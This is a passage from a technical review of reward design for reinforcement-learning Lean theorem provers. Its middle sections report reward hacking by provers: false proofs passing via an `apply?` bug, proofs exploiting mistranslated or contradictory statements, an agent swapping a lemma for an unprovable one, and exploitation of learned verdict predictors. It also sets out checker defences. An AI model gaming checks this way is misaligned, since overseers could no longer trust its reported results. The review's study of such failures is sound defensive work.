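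The error bars may also understate the uncertainty. Kim and Yun report results from the final version of each model, so the bars seem to measure how much the score varies when the same model attempts the problems again. Retraining the model would add more variation. In a related experiment, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues trained a prover twice with different random seeds (*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, 2026). The two versions differed by 0.5 points with one attempt per miniF2F problem and by 0.3 points with 32. If Kim and Yun's runs vary by a similar amount, STP's 1.3-point gain is probably real, while DeepSeek's 0.4-point gain could easily be chance.

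### Which parts of the method matter?

Kim and Yun also trained STP with parts of the method removed or changed. These scores are again for 64 attempts:

| Version | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Tactic rewards without the GRPO outcome reward | 56.8% ± 0.6 | 17.9% ± 0.8 |
| Same penalty (−0.10) for valid and faulty tactics | 58.7% ± 0.8 | 18.1% ± 0.6 |
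| No first-error propagation | 58.2% ± 0.7 | 18.3% ± 0.3 |
| No subtraction of the success share | 57.4% ± 0.7 | 18.3% ± 0.5 |
| Tactic reward on every token of the tactic | 57.8% ± 0.7 | 18.1% ± 0.8 |
| Tactic reward on the last token | 57.5% ± 0.6 | 17.7% ± 0.5 |

**The outcome reward is essential.** When trained with tactic rewards alone, STP did about as well on miniF2F as it had before reinforcement learning and somewhat worse on ProofNet. Kim and Yun found that this version stopped improving early, which they attribute to the lack of an overall objective. Its tactic rewards still depended on the outcome, since a tactic could score 1 only in an accepted proof.

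**Telling valid steps from faulty ones added little on miniF2F.** When every tactic in a failed script got −0.10, regardless of where the script had gone wrong, STP still scored 58.7% with 64 attempts, only half a point below the full method. With 32 attempts it scored 57.7%, against 57.1% for the full method. Much of the improvement over GRPO must therefore have other causes, possibly the extra weight on the tokens that choose a tactic or the training signal from groups in which every attempt failed. Telling valid steps from faulty ones may matter more on ProofNet, where the full method was about a point better with both 32 and 64 attempts, but a point there is only two problems.

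Removing first-error propagation lowered the score by 1.0 points on miniF2F and 0.7 on ProofNet. Without this rule, a tactic after the first error could get the milder penalty if Lean reported no error in it. These drops fit Kim and Yun's argument for the rule, though the error bars on miniF2F overlap.

Where the reward was placed mattered more on miniF2F. Moving the tactic reward from the first token to the last lowered the score by 1.7 points, and spreading it over the whole tactic lowered it by 1.4. Either change left STP slightly below plain GRPO. Kim and Yun also tried adding the reward to the 10% of tokens in each tactic that the model was least certain about, since these might also mark decisions. That version scored 57.1%.

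Kim and Yun tested all these versions on the same problems they used for the main result. If those scores influenced their choice of final design, its lead will be partly luck.

Kim and Yun present two pairs of proofs to show what the trained prover does differently. In one pair, both provers try to show that |1 + z|² + |1 − z|² = 4 for a complex number z with |z| = 1. The prover trained with tactic rewards first used `rw` to replace the squared absolute values with a form that Lean's library can expand. The original prover skipped this step, and its proof failed. Kim and Yun call these examples anecdotal and point to the benchmark scores for evidence.

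### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Kim and Yun also analyze a failure on the first problem of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The formal statement includes the answer, which is that f is either zero everywhere or has the form f(z) = 2z + c.

The prover substituted nine pairs of numbers for a and b, from (0, 0) to (2, 2). It then simplified the resulting equations and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic with whole numbers. The call failed because `omega` can't reason about an unknown function at every integer.

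The failure of `omega` received −0.10. The substitutions and simplifications before it ran without errors, so they received the milder −0.05. But the plan could not have worked, because nine equations about particular numbers can't determine f everywhere. Substitution does work if b remains a variable. Setting a to 0 and then to 1 gives f(b + 1) − f(b) = (f(2) − f(0)) / 2, so f changes by the same amount each time b increases by 1 and must be linear.

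The prover's mistake was its choice of substitutions, but the reward penalized the last line more. Kim and Yun acknowledge that their method can't detect that the earlier steps made no progress. Lean checks whether a tactic runs, and all of those steps ran. To penalize them more heavily, the overseer would need an estimate of whether the remaining goal was provable, which a critic trained by search can supply.

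### Does reward shaping justify the scores?

Adding rewards for intermediate steps can change what a learner is trying to achieve. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of extra reward that doesn't. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here r is the original reward, s′ is the state after the step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Under the conditions of their theorem, the new reward has the same best policies as the old one.

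With γ = 1, you can see this from the totals. Suppose the potential in the induction proof is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after `induction k`, 0.7 after `exact h₀`, 0.9 after `rw`, and 0 once the script ends. The extra rewards are +0.3, +0.2, +0.2 and −0.9, which add up to −0.2. Now suppose a script opens with `exfalso`, which drops the potential to 0, and then fails. Its extra rewards are −0.2 and 0, which also add up to −0.2. The total is the same for every script, so only the verdict can make one script better than another. The extra rewards still help learning because they show earlier which steps were promising.

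Kim and Yun use this theory to interpret their scores. Their ideal potential is the probability that the prover will complete the proof without an error. If the prover gets each of four tactics right with probability 0.9, the potential starts at about 0.66. It rises to 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and finally 1 as the tactics succeed, or drops to 0 at the first error. Their three scores roughly follow this pattern. Successful proofs get the highest score, steps before an error get a lower one, and steps from the error onwards get the lowest.

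The guarantee doesn't carry over to these scores, because a potential has to depend only on the current state. Kim and Yun show that, for any single script, working backwards from the end gives potentials whose changes match its scores. But two scripts may need different potentials for the same states, which no single function of the state can provide. For example, if a script opens with `induction k` and succeeds, the potential has to rise by 1 at that step, but if another script opens the same way and later fails, it has to fall by 0.05.

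The total scores also differ. The four-tactic proof totals 4, a one-line proof by `linarith` totals 1, and the script with the wrong last line totals −0.25. Kim and Yun's algorithm trains each tactic on its own score instead of the total, which avoids rewarding the longer proof four times as much. But the theorem is about total reward, so this is another reason it doesn't apply. They also tested a version that credited each tactic with later rewards, and it scored only 57.5% on miniF2F.

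The ideal potential also has a weakness, because it treats every step without an error as progress. In the induction proof, the tactic `exfalso` runs without an error but reduces the chance of success to zero. The substitutions in the olympiad problem did the same, if the prover was committed to using only those nine equations.

Kim and Yun present shaping as a way to think about the design and claim no guarantee. They rely on the benchmark results to show that the design works.

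### Rewarding features of successful proofs

In Leanabell-Prover-V2, Ji and colleagues tried more detailed rewards in 2025 and had less success. They worked with a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover that reasons at length before writing a script and can revise it after seeing Lean's errors. A failed proof got a fixed reward. A successful one could earn an extra reward for one of three features:

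- **Tactic count**, the number of steps in the proof.
- **Automation**, the average "power" of its tactics according to a fixed list, on which tactics such as `ring` and `linarith` count as powerful.
- **Goal reduction**, calculated for each tactic as max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before).

They trained the prover with each reward separately and gave it 32 attempts at each miniF2F test problem.

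| Reward | miniF2F test |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| With tactic count | 69.2% |
| With automation | 68.0% |
| With goal reduction | 67.2% |

The prover solved one fewer problem with the reward for automation than with the plain verdict, and three fewer with the reward for goal reduction. Ji and colleagues give no error bars for these runs, so the differences could be noise. They concluded that the plain verdict was sufficient and used it for their main results.

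The running example suggests why counting goals could mislead a prover. `induction k` took some thought, and the rest of the proof depends on it, but it earns 0 because it turns one goal into two. `exact h₀` closes the easy case and earns 0.5. The `rw` step also took some thought, but it earns 0 because it leaves the number of goals unchanged. `exact k_ih` earns 1.

The gain from counting tactics is hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues say that fewer tactics often indicate a more elegant proof, but their formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs.

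These results don't contradict Kim and Yun's, because the two methods reward different things. Ji and colleagues gave the extra rewards only for successful proofs, so their prover learned which correct proofs to prefer but got no credit for a sound opening in a failed proof. Their experiment is evidence against those particular measures of quality, but it provides little evidence about partial credit.

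A reward for goal reduction may work better in a stepwise prover. In *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) trained LeanListener, a version of ReProver, which looks up relevant library theorems before proposing each tactic. LeanListener was penalized for tactics that Lean rejected and rewarded for tactics that Lean accepted, with the reward for accepted tactics also depending on the number of goals left. They report that it proved more theorems than ReProver, and more efficiently.

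Two features of that experiment favoured rewards for valid steps. Many of ReProver's failures came from tactics that had faulty syntax or didn't apply to the current goal, so teaching it to avoid them addressed a common problem. Training also followed human proofs, moving to the next state in the human proof after scoring the prover's suggestions at the current one, so a valid but useless suggestion never led it to a dead end.

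### Learned reward models

Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it is useful, so several groups have tried to train a model to judge usefulness or to test whether existing models can. Stepwise provers already use critics, trained by search, to judge this. Kripner and Straka's NanoProof has such a critic, as does the 1.7-billion-parameter prover in *Reap* (2026). *Reap* proposes further research on rewards for "meaningful proof progress". The newer models don't need a search to produce their training labels.

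Leibniz, a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, evaluates a step described in ordinary language against the current Lean proof state. It writes a critique, then scores the step from 1 to 5 for logic, fit with the proof state, and clarity. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Leanabell-Prover-V2, trained it on about 1,800 expert-scored examples in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*.

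The separate score for fit is meant to catch errors that a fluent argument can hide. In one test case, the goal was to show that n · n > 0 given n > 0, and the proposed step applied the Pythagorean theorem to the sides of a triangle. The theorem is true but irrelevant to the goal, so the step is meant to get a moderate score for logic and a low one for fit.

The program calculates the reward by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives 40% to a score of 3 and 60% to a score of 4, the reward is 3.6. Two steps that would both round to 4 can therefore get different rewards.

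On 400 held-out examples, Leibniz ranked a correct proposal above a flawed one 84.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for GPT-4o without special training. Ji, Tan and colleagues have not yet used Leibniz to train a prover. Its accuracy on a fixed test set may not hold once a prover learns to write proposals that Leibniz scores highly.

Judging complete proofs has also been difficult. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the correct Lean proof from a pair, using 250 pairs of one correct and one incorrect proof. Each pair was shown in both orders, and a model got credit only if it chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score about 25%. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, scored 59.8% overall and 46% on pairs where the incorrect proof differed from the correct one by a single small change.

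Models trained specifically to write Lean proofs did much worse. The best of them, a version of Goedel-Prover-V2, scored 24.4%. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 9.4%, mostly because it nearly always preferred whichever proof came first. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that training on correct proofs doesn't teach a prover to find errors. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

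Lean can already separate correct proofs from incorrect ones, so in training a learned reward would be most useful for judging which of two failed proofs came closer. None of the benchmark's 250 pairs tests that.

To save time, Milikic and colleagues trained models to predict Lean's verdicts. Checking 1,024 scripts with Lean took about 420 seconds, or 40% of each training step. Their system ran Lean and the predictors at the same time and stopped Lean when the predictors finished, after about 90 seconds. It kept the 43% of verdicts that Lean had returned by then and used predictions for the rest.

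This shortened each training step by about 31% and barely lowered the prover's score. It solved 62.2% of miniF2F with one attempt per problem, compared with 62.4% when Lean supplied all the rewards. Cutting Lean's time limit to 13 seconds per script saved as much time but lowered the score to 59.8%. Some of that drop may have come from correct proofs that ran out of time. When Milikic and colleagues rechecked scripts that had exceeded a 60-second limit, 58.1% of those that Lean could now resolve were valid.

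The predictions became less reliable as the prover trained on them. The share of invalid scripts that the predictors accepted rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250. In runs with weaker predictors, it reached 74.1% and 99.6%. Milikic and colleagues consider this consistent with the prover learning to exploit the predictors' mistakes. Lean's real verdicts may have limited the damage in the main run.

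One of their models also predicts the first error and the goal before each tactic, which is the information Kim and Yun's method needs. Its predictions are much better for valid scripts than for invalid ones, where step rewards would be most useful. In a test on 1,002 invalid scripts, it found no error in 260, so Kim and Yun's rule would give every tactic in those 260 a score of 1.

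## How can a prover earn reward without useful proving?

A prover can earn reward without useful proving if the checker accepts something that is not a proof, if the formal theorem differs from the one its author intended, or if the prover is rewarded for valid steps that make no progress. The first two problems affect stepwise and whole-proof provers alike, because every reward is given on the assumption that the checker and the formal statement are correct. The third arises only with step rewards, but developers can use step rewards with either kind of prover.

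### False proofs that passed the check

When DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that the 7-billion-parameter version, working without written reasoning, had unexpectedly solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not. This raised the two models' combined total from 49 to 62. The researchers presented this as a skill the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning. Its proofs often used library facts about cardinal numbers (the sizes of sets), which the larger model's proofs did not.

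The next day, a reader in the Lean community's chat thread on the prover by Ren and colleagues pointed out that both of the small model's sample proofs relied on `apply?`, a tactic people use while writing a proof to search the library for lemmas that might fit. If no lemma finishes the goal, `apply?` closes it with the same placeholder as `sorry`, and Lean normally prints a warning. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, `apply?` combined with a particular type error made Lean silently drop the theorem before it reached the kernel. The facts about cardinal numbers produced that type error.

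The kernel therefore never accepted a false proof. DeepSeek's checking code apparently relied on Lean's messages and counted a proof as successful if they reported no problem.

Three published proofs depended on the bug: the small model's two PutnamBench samples and one proof of a miniF2F validation problem. Users reran all 439 published miniF2F solutions with stricter checks and found no other false ones, so the score of 88.9% on the test problems did not change. According to the thread, the revised paper acknowledges that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and it lowers the count for one category of validation problems from 18 to 17.

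The large model's PutnamBench total also fell, from 49 to 47, but this was because two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems and had to be corrected. George Tsoukalas, who runs the benchmark's leaderboard, found them after checking all 49 proofs with SafeVerify, a stricter tool, which every proof passed. *Goedel-Prover-V2* uses the corrected total for comparison.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat the case as an example of a model learning to exploit a loophole through reinforcement learning. This is plausible because GRPO reinforces an attempt most when it is the only success in its group, and a false proof was most likely to be the only success on problems the model couldn't solve legitimately. But the published evidence consists of finished proofs, not training records, so it doesn't show how often training rewarded the trick.

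It is also unclear whether the large model used it. The revised paper says it did not, but one user noted that a table of the large model's results had counted the false miniF2F proof. Those validation results had accumulated throughout training, when a 7-billion-parameter prover was also filling in subgoals, so either model could have written the proof.

The behavior persisted in the released model. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a proof by the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that tried several ordinary tactics and then fell back on `apply?`. A text search for `sorry` found nothing, but a list of the axioms the proof used revealed the placeholder. When the researchers removed `apply?`, the proof no longer compiled.

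Simple programming mistakes can have the same effect without any exploit. The checking code in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) at first failed to recognize the wording of Lean's warning about `sorry`. Correcting this affected 224 attempts, all by a Qwen model. The researchers then resubmitted all 7,217 proofs that still counted as successes, and all of them passed.

Both regimes are vulnerable to bugs that let false proofs through. The bug behind the 12 false proofs from Kripner's prover affected proofs built tactic by tactic, whereas the `apply?` bug got through a check of whole scripts. A stepwise system can, however, reject a placeholder as soon as a tactic introduces it. Kripner and colleagues ban `apply?` by default in LeanTree. The Lean interface in *Seed-Prover* (2025), which can run single steps or whole proofs, allows the tactic but adds safeguards and verifies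 the finished proof with Lean itself.

### Four defences

| Defence | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel replay | Runs the compiled proof through the kernel again | A theorem that Lean never recorded, which leaves nothing to replay |
| Permitted axioms | Rejects a proof that relies on any axiom outside a short list | A theorem whose statement is wrong |
| Fixed theorem statement | Compares the compiled statement with a reference copy | A mistake in the reference copy |
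| Ban on placeholders | Rejects `sorry`, its synonym `admit`, and tactics that can insert them | A placeholder from a source that is not on the list |

The `apply?` case shows why a checker needs more than one of these checks. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, points out that kernel replay alone would have missed the false proofs because Lean had never recorded the theorems. Listing each theorem's axioms would have exposed them, since Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. But while investigating the case, Thomas Zhu found that the command for listing axioms was also faulty. In Lean 4.19.0, it could report that a "theorem" using `sorry` to prove "False" depended on no axioms, although Lean also printed an error message.

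The usual list allows three axioms, which cover the equality of equivalent propositions, the axiom of choice, and quotients. It excludes the axiom that `sorry` adds and the one used by `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a goal by running compiled code. A proof that uses `native_decide` depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`.

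Earlier lines in the file can change what a theorem means, so fixing the theorem's text is not enough. A user in the thread on the prover by Ren and colleagues demonstrated this by redefining the notation for square roots and then "proving" that √2 = 2. SafeVerify rejected the file because the compiled statement no longer matched the original. A person devised this trick, but a prover that can write definitions before the theorem could in principle do the same. *Magenta* (2026) holds the target theorem fixed and treats a changed target, a forbidden word or a rejection by SafeVerify as a failed attempt.

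In *Numina Fuse*, Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe an application for supervising AI agents that translate mathematics into Lean. They compared seven models on 52 lemmas and counted a proof only if a tool called comparator could replay it in Lean's kernel using just the three standard axioms. Each model proved between 45 and 52 of the lemmas.

In everyday work, Fuse checks only that a finished lemma compiles without errors or `sorry`. Asher and colleagues expected to fix remaining problems near the end of a project, and they checked the axioms of their main theorem before releasing it. Delaying checks is riskier in reinforcement learning, where a false proof can change the model as soon as it earns a reward. One contributor to Rute's discussion therefore advised developers to put the safest available check inside the training loop, even though it would slow training.

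A prover might also attack the checking program, because Lean can run arbitrary code while it compiles a file. Users in the DeepSeek thread raised this possibility but had no example of a prover doing it. Fuse guards against it by confining each agent's process with operating system restrictions.

### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

A proof of the wrong theorem can pass all four defences even when they work perfectly. CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, once contained such a theorem. The original problem, from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. The Lean version was meant to state that N was minimal by assuming that no smaller number was a period.

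The translator overlooked that zero counts as a period of every word in Lean, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumption ruled this out, so the hypotheses were contradictory. A prover could therefore start with `exfalso` and prove `False` by applying the assumption to zero, without using any of the combinatorics.

According to the DeepSeek thread, the revised paper by Ren and colleagues shows their prover exploiting this contradiction. CombiBench has since corrected the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a similar discovery in research mathematics. Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public database, by proving a weaker version than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the prover found a trivial proof.

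Neither regime's feedback can reveal such an error, because Lean has no access to the original problem. For the CombiBench problem, an outcome reward would correctly credit the script for proving the formal theorem, and a step reward would correctly credit every tactic as valid. A good critic would even give the goal "False" a high value, since it is provable here. Both kinds of reward would therefore encourage the prover to use the contradiction.

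The two tests from DeepSeek-Prover-V1, trying to prove "False" from the hypotheses and trying to prove the statement's negation, can find some of these errors. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses negation in a system that plans a proof as a network of lemmas. When the prover disproves a lemma, the system can repair or drop that lemma, but it can't change the target theorem. Neither test catches a statement that is true but too easy, like the two that Tsoukalas corrected.

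Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems including duplicates. The checkers found 398 defects that Lean could confirm, such as false statements and contradictory hypotheses. Language models can look for differences in meaning, but they raise many false alarms. On a set of 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

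Misstatements can also deny a prover reward that it should have earned. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with confirmed defects that made them unprovable, so both provers they tested scored zero. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three of the problems and the other solved two.

A theorem can pass an axiom check and still depend on an unproved hypothesis, because a hypothesis in the statement is not an axiom. Fuse's users helped formalize the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the dimension of sets that contain a unit line segment in every direction. The main theorem uses only the three standard axioms, but it takes a difficult estimate as a hypothesis. Asher and colleagues state this openly, and the released version includes another team's proof of the estimate, though the axiom check would have passed without it.

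During the same project, an agent that couldn't prove a lemma replaced its statement with a stronger, unprovable one. A mathematician caught the change in review, and people later found three similar errors. In response, Asher and colleagues had their reviewing agents look for counterexamples and impossible hypotheses, and compare each Lean statement with the informal one.

### Valid steps that make no progress

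A prover can pad its work with unnecessary steps, and a stricter checker can't prevent this because the steps are valid. Suppose a finished proof earns 1 and each accepted step earns 0.05. The prover could repeatedly state and prove that 0 = 0. After 20 of these steps, it would have earned as much as it would for a finished proof, even if the theorem were false.

The next table compares several reward rules, assuming that training maximizes total reward. The proof is the four-tactic proof of n + k ≤ m + k. The near miss has the same first three tactics but a wrong last one. Every rule also gives 1 for a finished proof.

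| Rule for steps | Proof | Proof after 20 idle steps | 20 idle steps only | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 per accepted step | 1.20 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| −0.05 per attempted step | 0.80 | −0.20 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
| +0.05 per goal closed | 1.10 | 2.10 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| +0.05 per goal closed, −0.05 per extra goal opened | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.05 per step in the shortest finished proof | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |

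Under the first rule, the prover earns the most reward by padding its script to the maximum length and then finishing the proof. If it can't finish, it still earns more by stalling than by getting three-quarters of the way through a genuine attempt.

Negative scores remove the incentive to stall but create an incentive to give up, because an empty script scores 0 and any proof with more than 20 tactics scores less. A designer who penalizes steps has to score failure lower than the longest proof worth finding, or forbid the prover from stopping early.

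Rewarding a prover for each goal it closes also rewards idle steps, because the prover can create trivial goals just to close them. Leanabell-Prover-V2's reward for reducing the number of goals ignored increases, so it would have the same weakness if summed over a proof.

Subtracting reward for each extra goal closes this loophole. An attempt starts with one goal, and an unfinished attempt still has at least one, so its steps can't earn more than 0 in total. This resembles potential-based shaping, with fewer open goals counting as a better state. But the rule gives little guidance. It penalizes `induction k`, which the proof needs, gives 0 to `exfalso`, which ruins the proof, and scores the near miss no higher than 20 idle steps.

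Rewarding only the steps in the shortest finished proof removes the reward for padding, and HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS) learned best from minimal proofs on most of its tests. But the near miss then earns nothing, even though partial credit for failed attempts was the main reason to use step rewards. A stepwise prover can recover some of that credit by treating each solved subgoal as a separate theorem, which in the near miss would reward the proof of n + 0 ≤ m + 0. The definition of "shortest" also matters, because a prover could shorten its proofs by relying on slow, powerful tactics.

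Researchers have observed padding, but a reward didn't necessarily cause it. *RePro* (2026) describes a failed attempt by the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to show that (x + 5)(x − 4) − x(x − 1) = 2x − 20 for a real number x. The script repeated `omega` for more than 100 lines, although that tactic handles only whole numbers. The prover had trained mainly on final verdicts, so a bonus for valid steps can't explain the repetition. *RePro* suggests that the prover falls back on arithmetic patterns it often generates.

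One of the published DeepSeek proofs also restates the same facts about three integers several times. An outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages this repetition, whereas a reward for each accepted tactic would increase with every restatement.

A prover could add idle steps to collect a bonus for each step, but this has not been observed, partly because developers have avoided such a simple bonus. AlphaProof penalizes each step, BFS-Prover-V2 uses its rewards only to select training examples, and Kim and Yun give negative scores to all tactics in failed scripts. But Kim and Yun's method gives every tactic in an accepted script the same positive score, so training can reinforce idle steps that appear in a correct proof.

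## What lies between one final check and a check at every step?

Many recent provers write long stretches of proof, as whole-proof provers do, but check them with the proof assistant several times before the proof is finished. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) report in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* that such provers held the top places on the PutnamBench leaderboard by 2026. The table orders the designs by how often they check within an attempt, starting with the least frequent. The last design has no fixed place in this order because the agent decides when to check.

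| Design | When the proof assistant runs | What it returns | What earned reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | After each complete script, two or three times | Error messages | Nothing (imitation), or the verdict on each script |
| Several turns | After each draft, up to eight times in one study | Error messages, or acceptance of a draft with gaps | Nothing (imitation) |
| Separate lemmas | Repeatedly, for each lemma | A result for each lemma | No special training |
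| Cut and resume | After each continuation of a partial proof, often thousands of times | The valid tactics and the state after each | The verdict on complete scripts |
| Free agent | Whenever the agent chooses | Errors, goals and types | Apparently only the finished result |

The overseer sees much more in the lower rows than in the first, but the training reward hardly changes. Developers who trained these systems with reinforcement learning still rewarded complete scripts or finished tasks.

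### Repairing a rejected script

Baldur (First, Ringer and colleagues, 2023), a prover for Isabelle, includes a second model trained to repair failed proofs. This model reads the theorem, the rejected proof and Isabelle's error message, then writes a new proof. In one attempt at a theorem about applying f to a sum over a set, Baldur started an induction without separating finite sets from infinite ones. Isabelle returned the error "Unable to figure out induct rule" for line 1, where the mistake was.

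The training examples paired failed proofs with the human proofs of the same theorems. The repair model therefore learned to replace a failed proof with the human one, even when a smaller change would have been enough.

When the limit was 16 scripts per theorem, using half of them for repairs raised the share of theorems proved from 34.8% to 36.3%, or by about 95 theorems. This gain depended on the error message, because a repair model that saw only the failed script did no better than sampling the same number of scripts from scratch. Isabelle reports only the first error, typically in the first couple of lines, so the model got little practice at fixing later mistakes.

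*Goedel-Prover-V2* uses a single model to write proofs and revise them. When Lean rejects a script, the model reads Lean's messages and can revise the script up to twice. In reinforcement learning, the model had to write a new proof for half of the inputs and make a first revision for the other half, and it got no reward for making a script easy to repair.

With 32 attempts per problem, revision raised the number of PutnamBench problems the larger model solved from 43 to 57. On miniF2F, revision added 2.3 points with 32 attempts but 0.8 with 1,024. A revised attempt can contain three scripts, so part of each gain may come from the extra tries.

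The developers also used the goals that failed scripts left open. Lean's `extract_goal` tactic turns such a goal and its hypotheses into a separate theorem. They added these theorems and their negations to the training problems, since an open goal may be false. The model can then learn from a checked proof of the missing part, and nobody has to estimate how useful the failed script was.

### Building a proof over several turns

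A model that writes good proofs may still be bad at using feedback. In *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, Gupta, Limperg and Ghai at Amazon found that the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did well on first attempts but almost never managed to use Lean's feedback. They built training data to teach this skill.

They started with about 120,000 correct proofs and turned 75,000 of them into sequences of drafts. The first draft is an outline of `have` statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. Each later draft fills a few gaps, and Lean confirms that it has no errors. They added 27,000 examples of fixing mistakes, including 12,000 that they made by having another model break a correct step.

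They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, and gave each version eight turns per problem on miniF2F's test set.

| Training | What the model sees at each turn | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen3-8B | All earlier attempts | 6% |
| Complete proofs | All earlier attempts | 38.9% |
| Complete proofs, drafts and error fixing | All earlier attempts | 50.4% |
| Complete proofs, drafts and error fixing | Only the latest attempt | 58.6% |

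The version trained only on complete proofs did better with eight independent attempts than with eight turns of feedback. The fully trained version, shown only its latest attempt, solved more problems in eight turns than any other version did in 32 independent attempts. It had also received more training overall, which may explain part of its lead. Running four of these eight-turn sessions per problem raised its score to 68.9%.

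Gupta and colleagues trained entirely by imitation and propose rewards for intermediate drafts as a next step. These rewards would need care, because Lean accepts an outline whenever its conclusion follows from its unproved claims. A prover could get an outline of any theorem accepted by claiming `False`, leaving the proof of that claim as `sorry`, and deriving the theorem from `False`.

A revision can also make a proof worse. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, Liu, Yu and He (2026) took ten faulty proofs of one theorem and tried five series of up to 32 repairs on each. Four of the proofs usually became valid within a few repairs, while two rarely did.

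Their system therefore keeps a revision only if a language model rates it more promising than the current version. After rejecting several revisions in a row, the system starts again with new proofs from two models, one specialized in Lean and one general-purpose.

On theorems from seven real Lean projects, the system's solve rate was 12.8 points higher than the average of its two models with 32 attempts each, and it made 21.9% fewer model calls. Some of the improvement came from combining the models, since sampling from both without repairs beat either one alone. An alternative system let a language model choose at each turn whether to sample a new proof or repair an old one. It did worse than the fixed procedure on all seven projects.

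### Proving lemmas separately

Goedel-Architect plans a proof as a network of lemmas, which Chung and colleagues call a blueprint, and gets a separate result for each lemma. The prover works on all the lemmas in parallel. For each one, it receives only the definitions and lemmas that the blueprint lists as dependencies, and it can call Lean repeatedly until it proves the lemma or runs out of budget.

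A lemma can come back in one of three conditions:

- **Proved.** The system keeps the proof while it revises the rest of the plan.
- **Disproved.** Lean has accepted a proof of the negation, so the statement has to change.
- **Open.** The prover gives its opinion on whether the statement is false or merely too hard to prove from the listed dependencies.

Lean has checked the first two results, but the diagnosis of an open lemma is only the prover's judgement. If the prover labels a true lemma false, the system may rewrite a sound plan.

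The first blueprint was enough to solve 200 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. After up to 16 rounds of revision, the total reached 508. Some of the increase comes from additional proving time, since each round also gives the prover another chance at the remaining lemmas.

Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, deal with a related decision, which is when to give up on one way of splitting a theorem and try another. LEVER estimates the cost in dollars of finishing each open goal. It adds up the costs of all the subgoals in a decomposition, because the proof needs every one, and then takes the cheapest decomposition of each goal:

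- cost of a decomposition = sum of the costs of its subgoals
- cost of a goal = minimum over its decompositions

Suppose one decomposition leaves subgoals with estimated costs of $0.10 and $0.30, while another leaves a single subgoal at $0.25. LEVER works on the second decomposition. If its subgoal turns out to be harder than expected, the estimate rises and the search may return to the first.

LEVER can also ask for a new decomposition. If the original estimate for a goal was $0.10 but its first decomposition came to $0.40, LEVER can estimate the cost of a fresh attempt as the geometric mean of the two, √(0.10 × 0.40) = $0.20. It tries one if that is sufficiently cheaper than finishing the current decomposition. The estimates act as a critic, but they come from a language model that has read 40 examples, with no training on search results.

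Jain and colleagues compared LEVER with an agent that works in one long conversation, using the same model and a limit of $3 per problem. On 80 PutnamBench problems, LEVER solved 96.3% at an average cost of $0.95, and the agent solved 80.0% at $1.44. Much of the saving came from shorter conversations about individual goals. They chose problems of medium to high difficulty, judged by how much an earlier run of the single-conversation agent had spent on each, so the gap could differ on the full benchmark.

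LEVER can also search for a particular kind of correct proof. In one experiment, it favoured proofs that avoid library results from outside the theorem's subject. This reduced the number of outside results by 42%, compared with 33% for rewriting finished proofs. The preference affects which goals are searched, and Lean still checks whether the proof is valid.

### Cutting a script at the first error

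DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 comes closest to stepwise proving while still writing the rest of the proof in one go. Xin and colleagues call its search method RMaxTS.

1. The model writes a complete script, and Lean runs it. If Lean accepts it, the search ends.
2. Otherwise, the program cuts the script at the first error and discards everything after that point.
3. It splits the valid part into tactics and adds the proof state after each one to a search tree. Tactics that produce the same state share a node.
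4. The search chooses a node, which can be anywhere in the tree.
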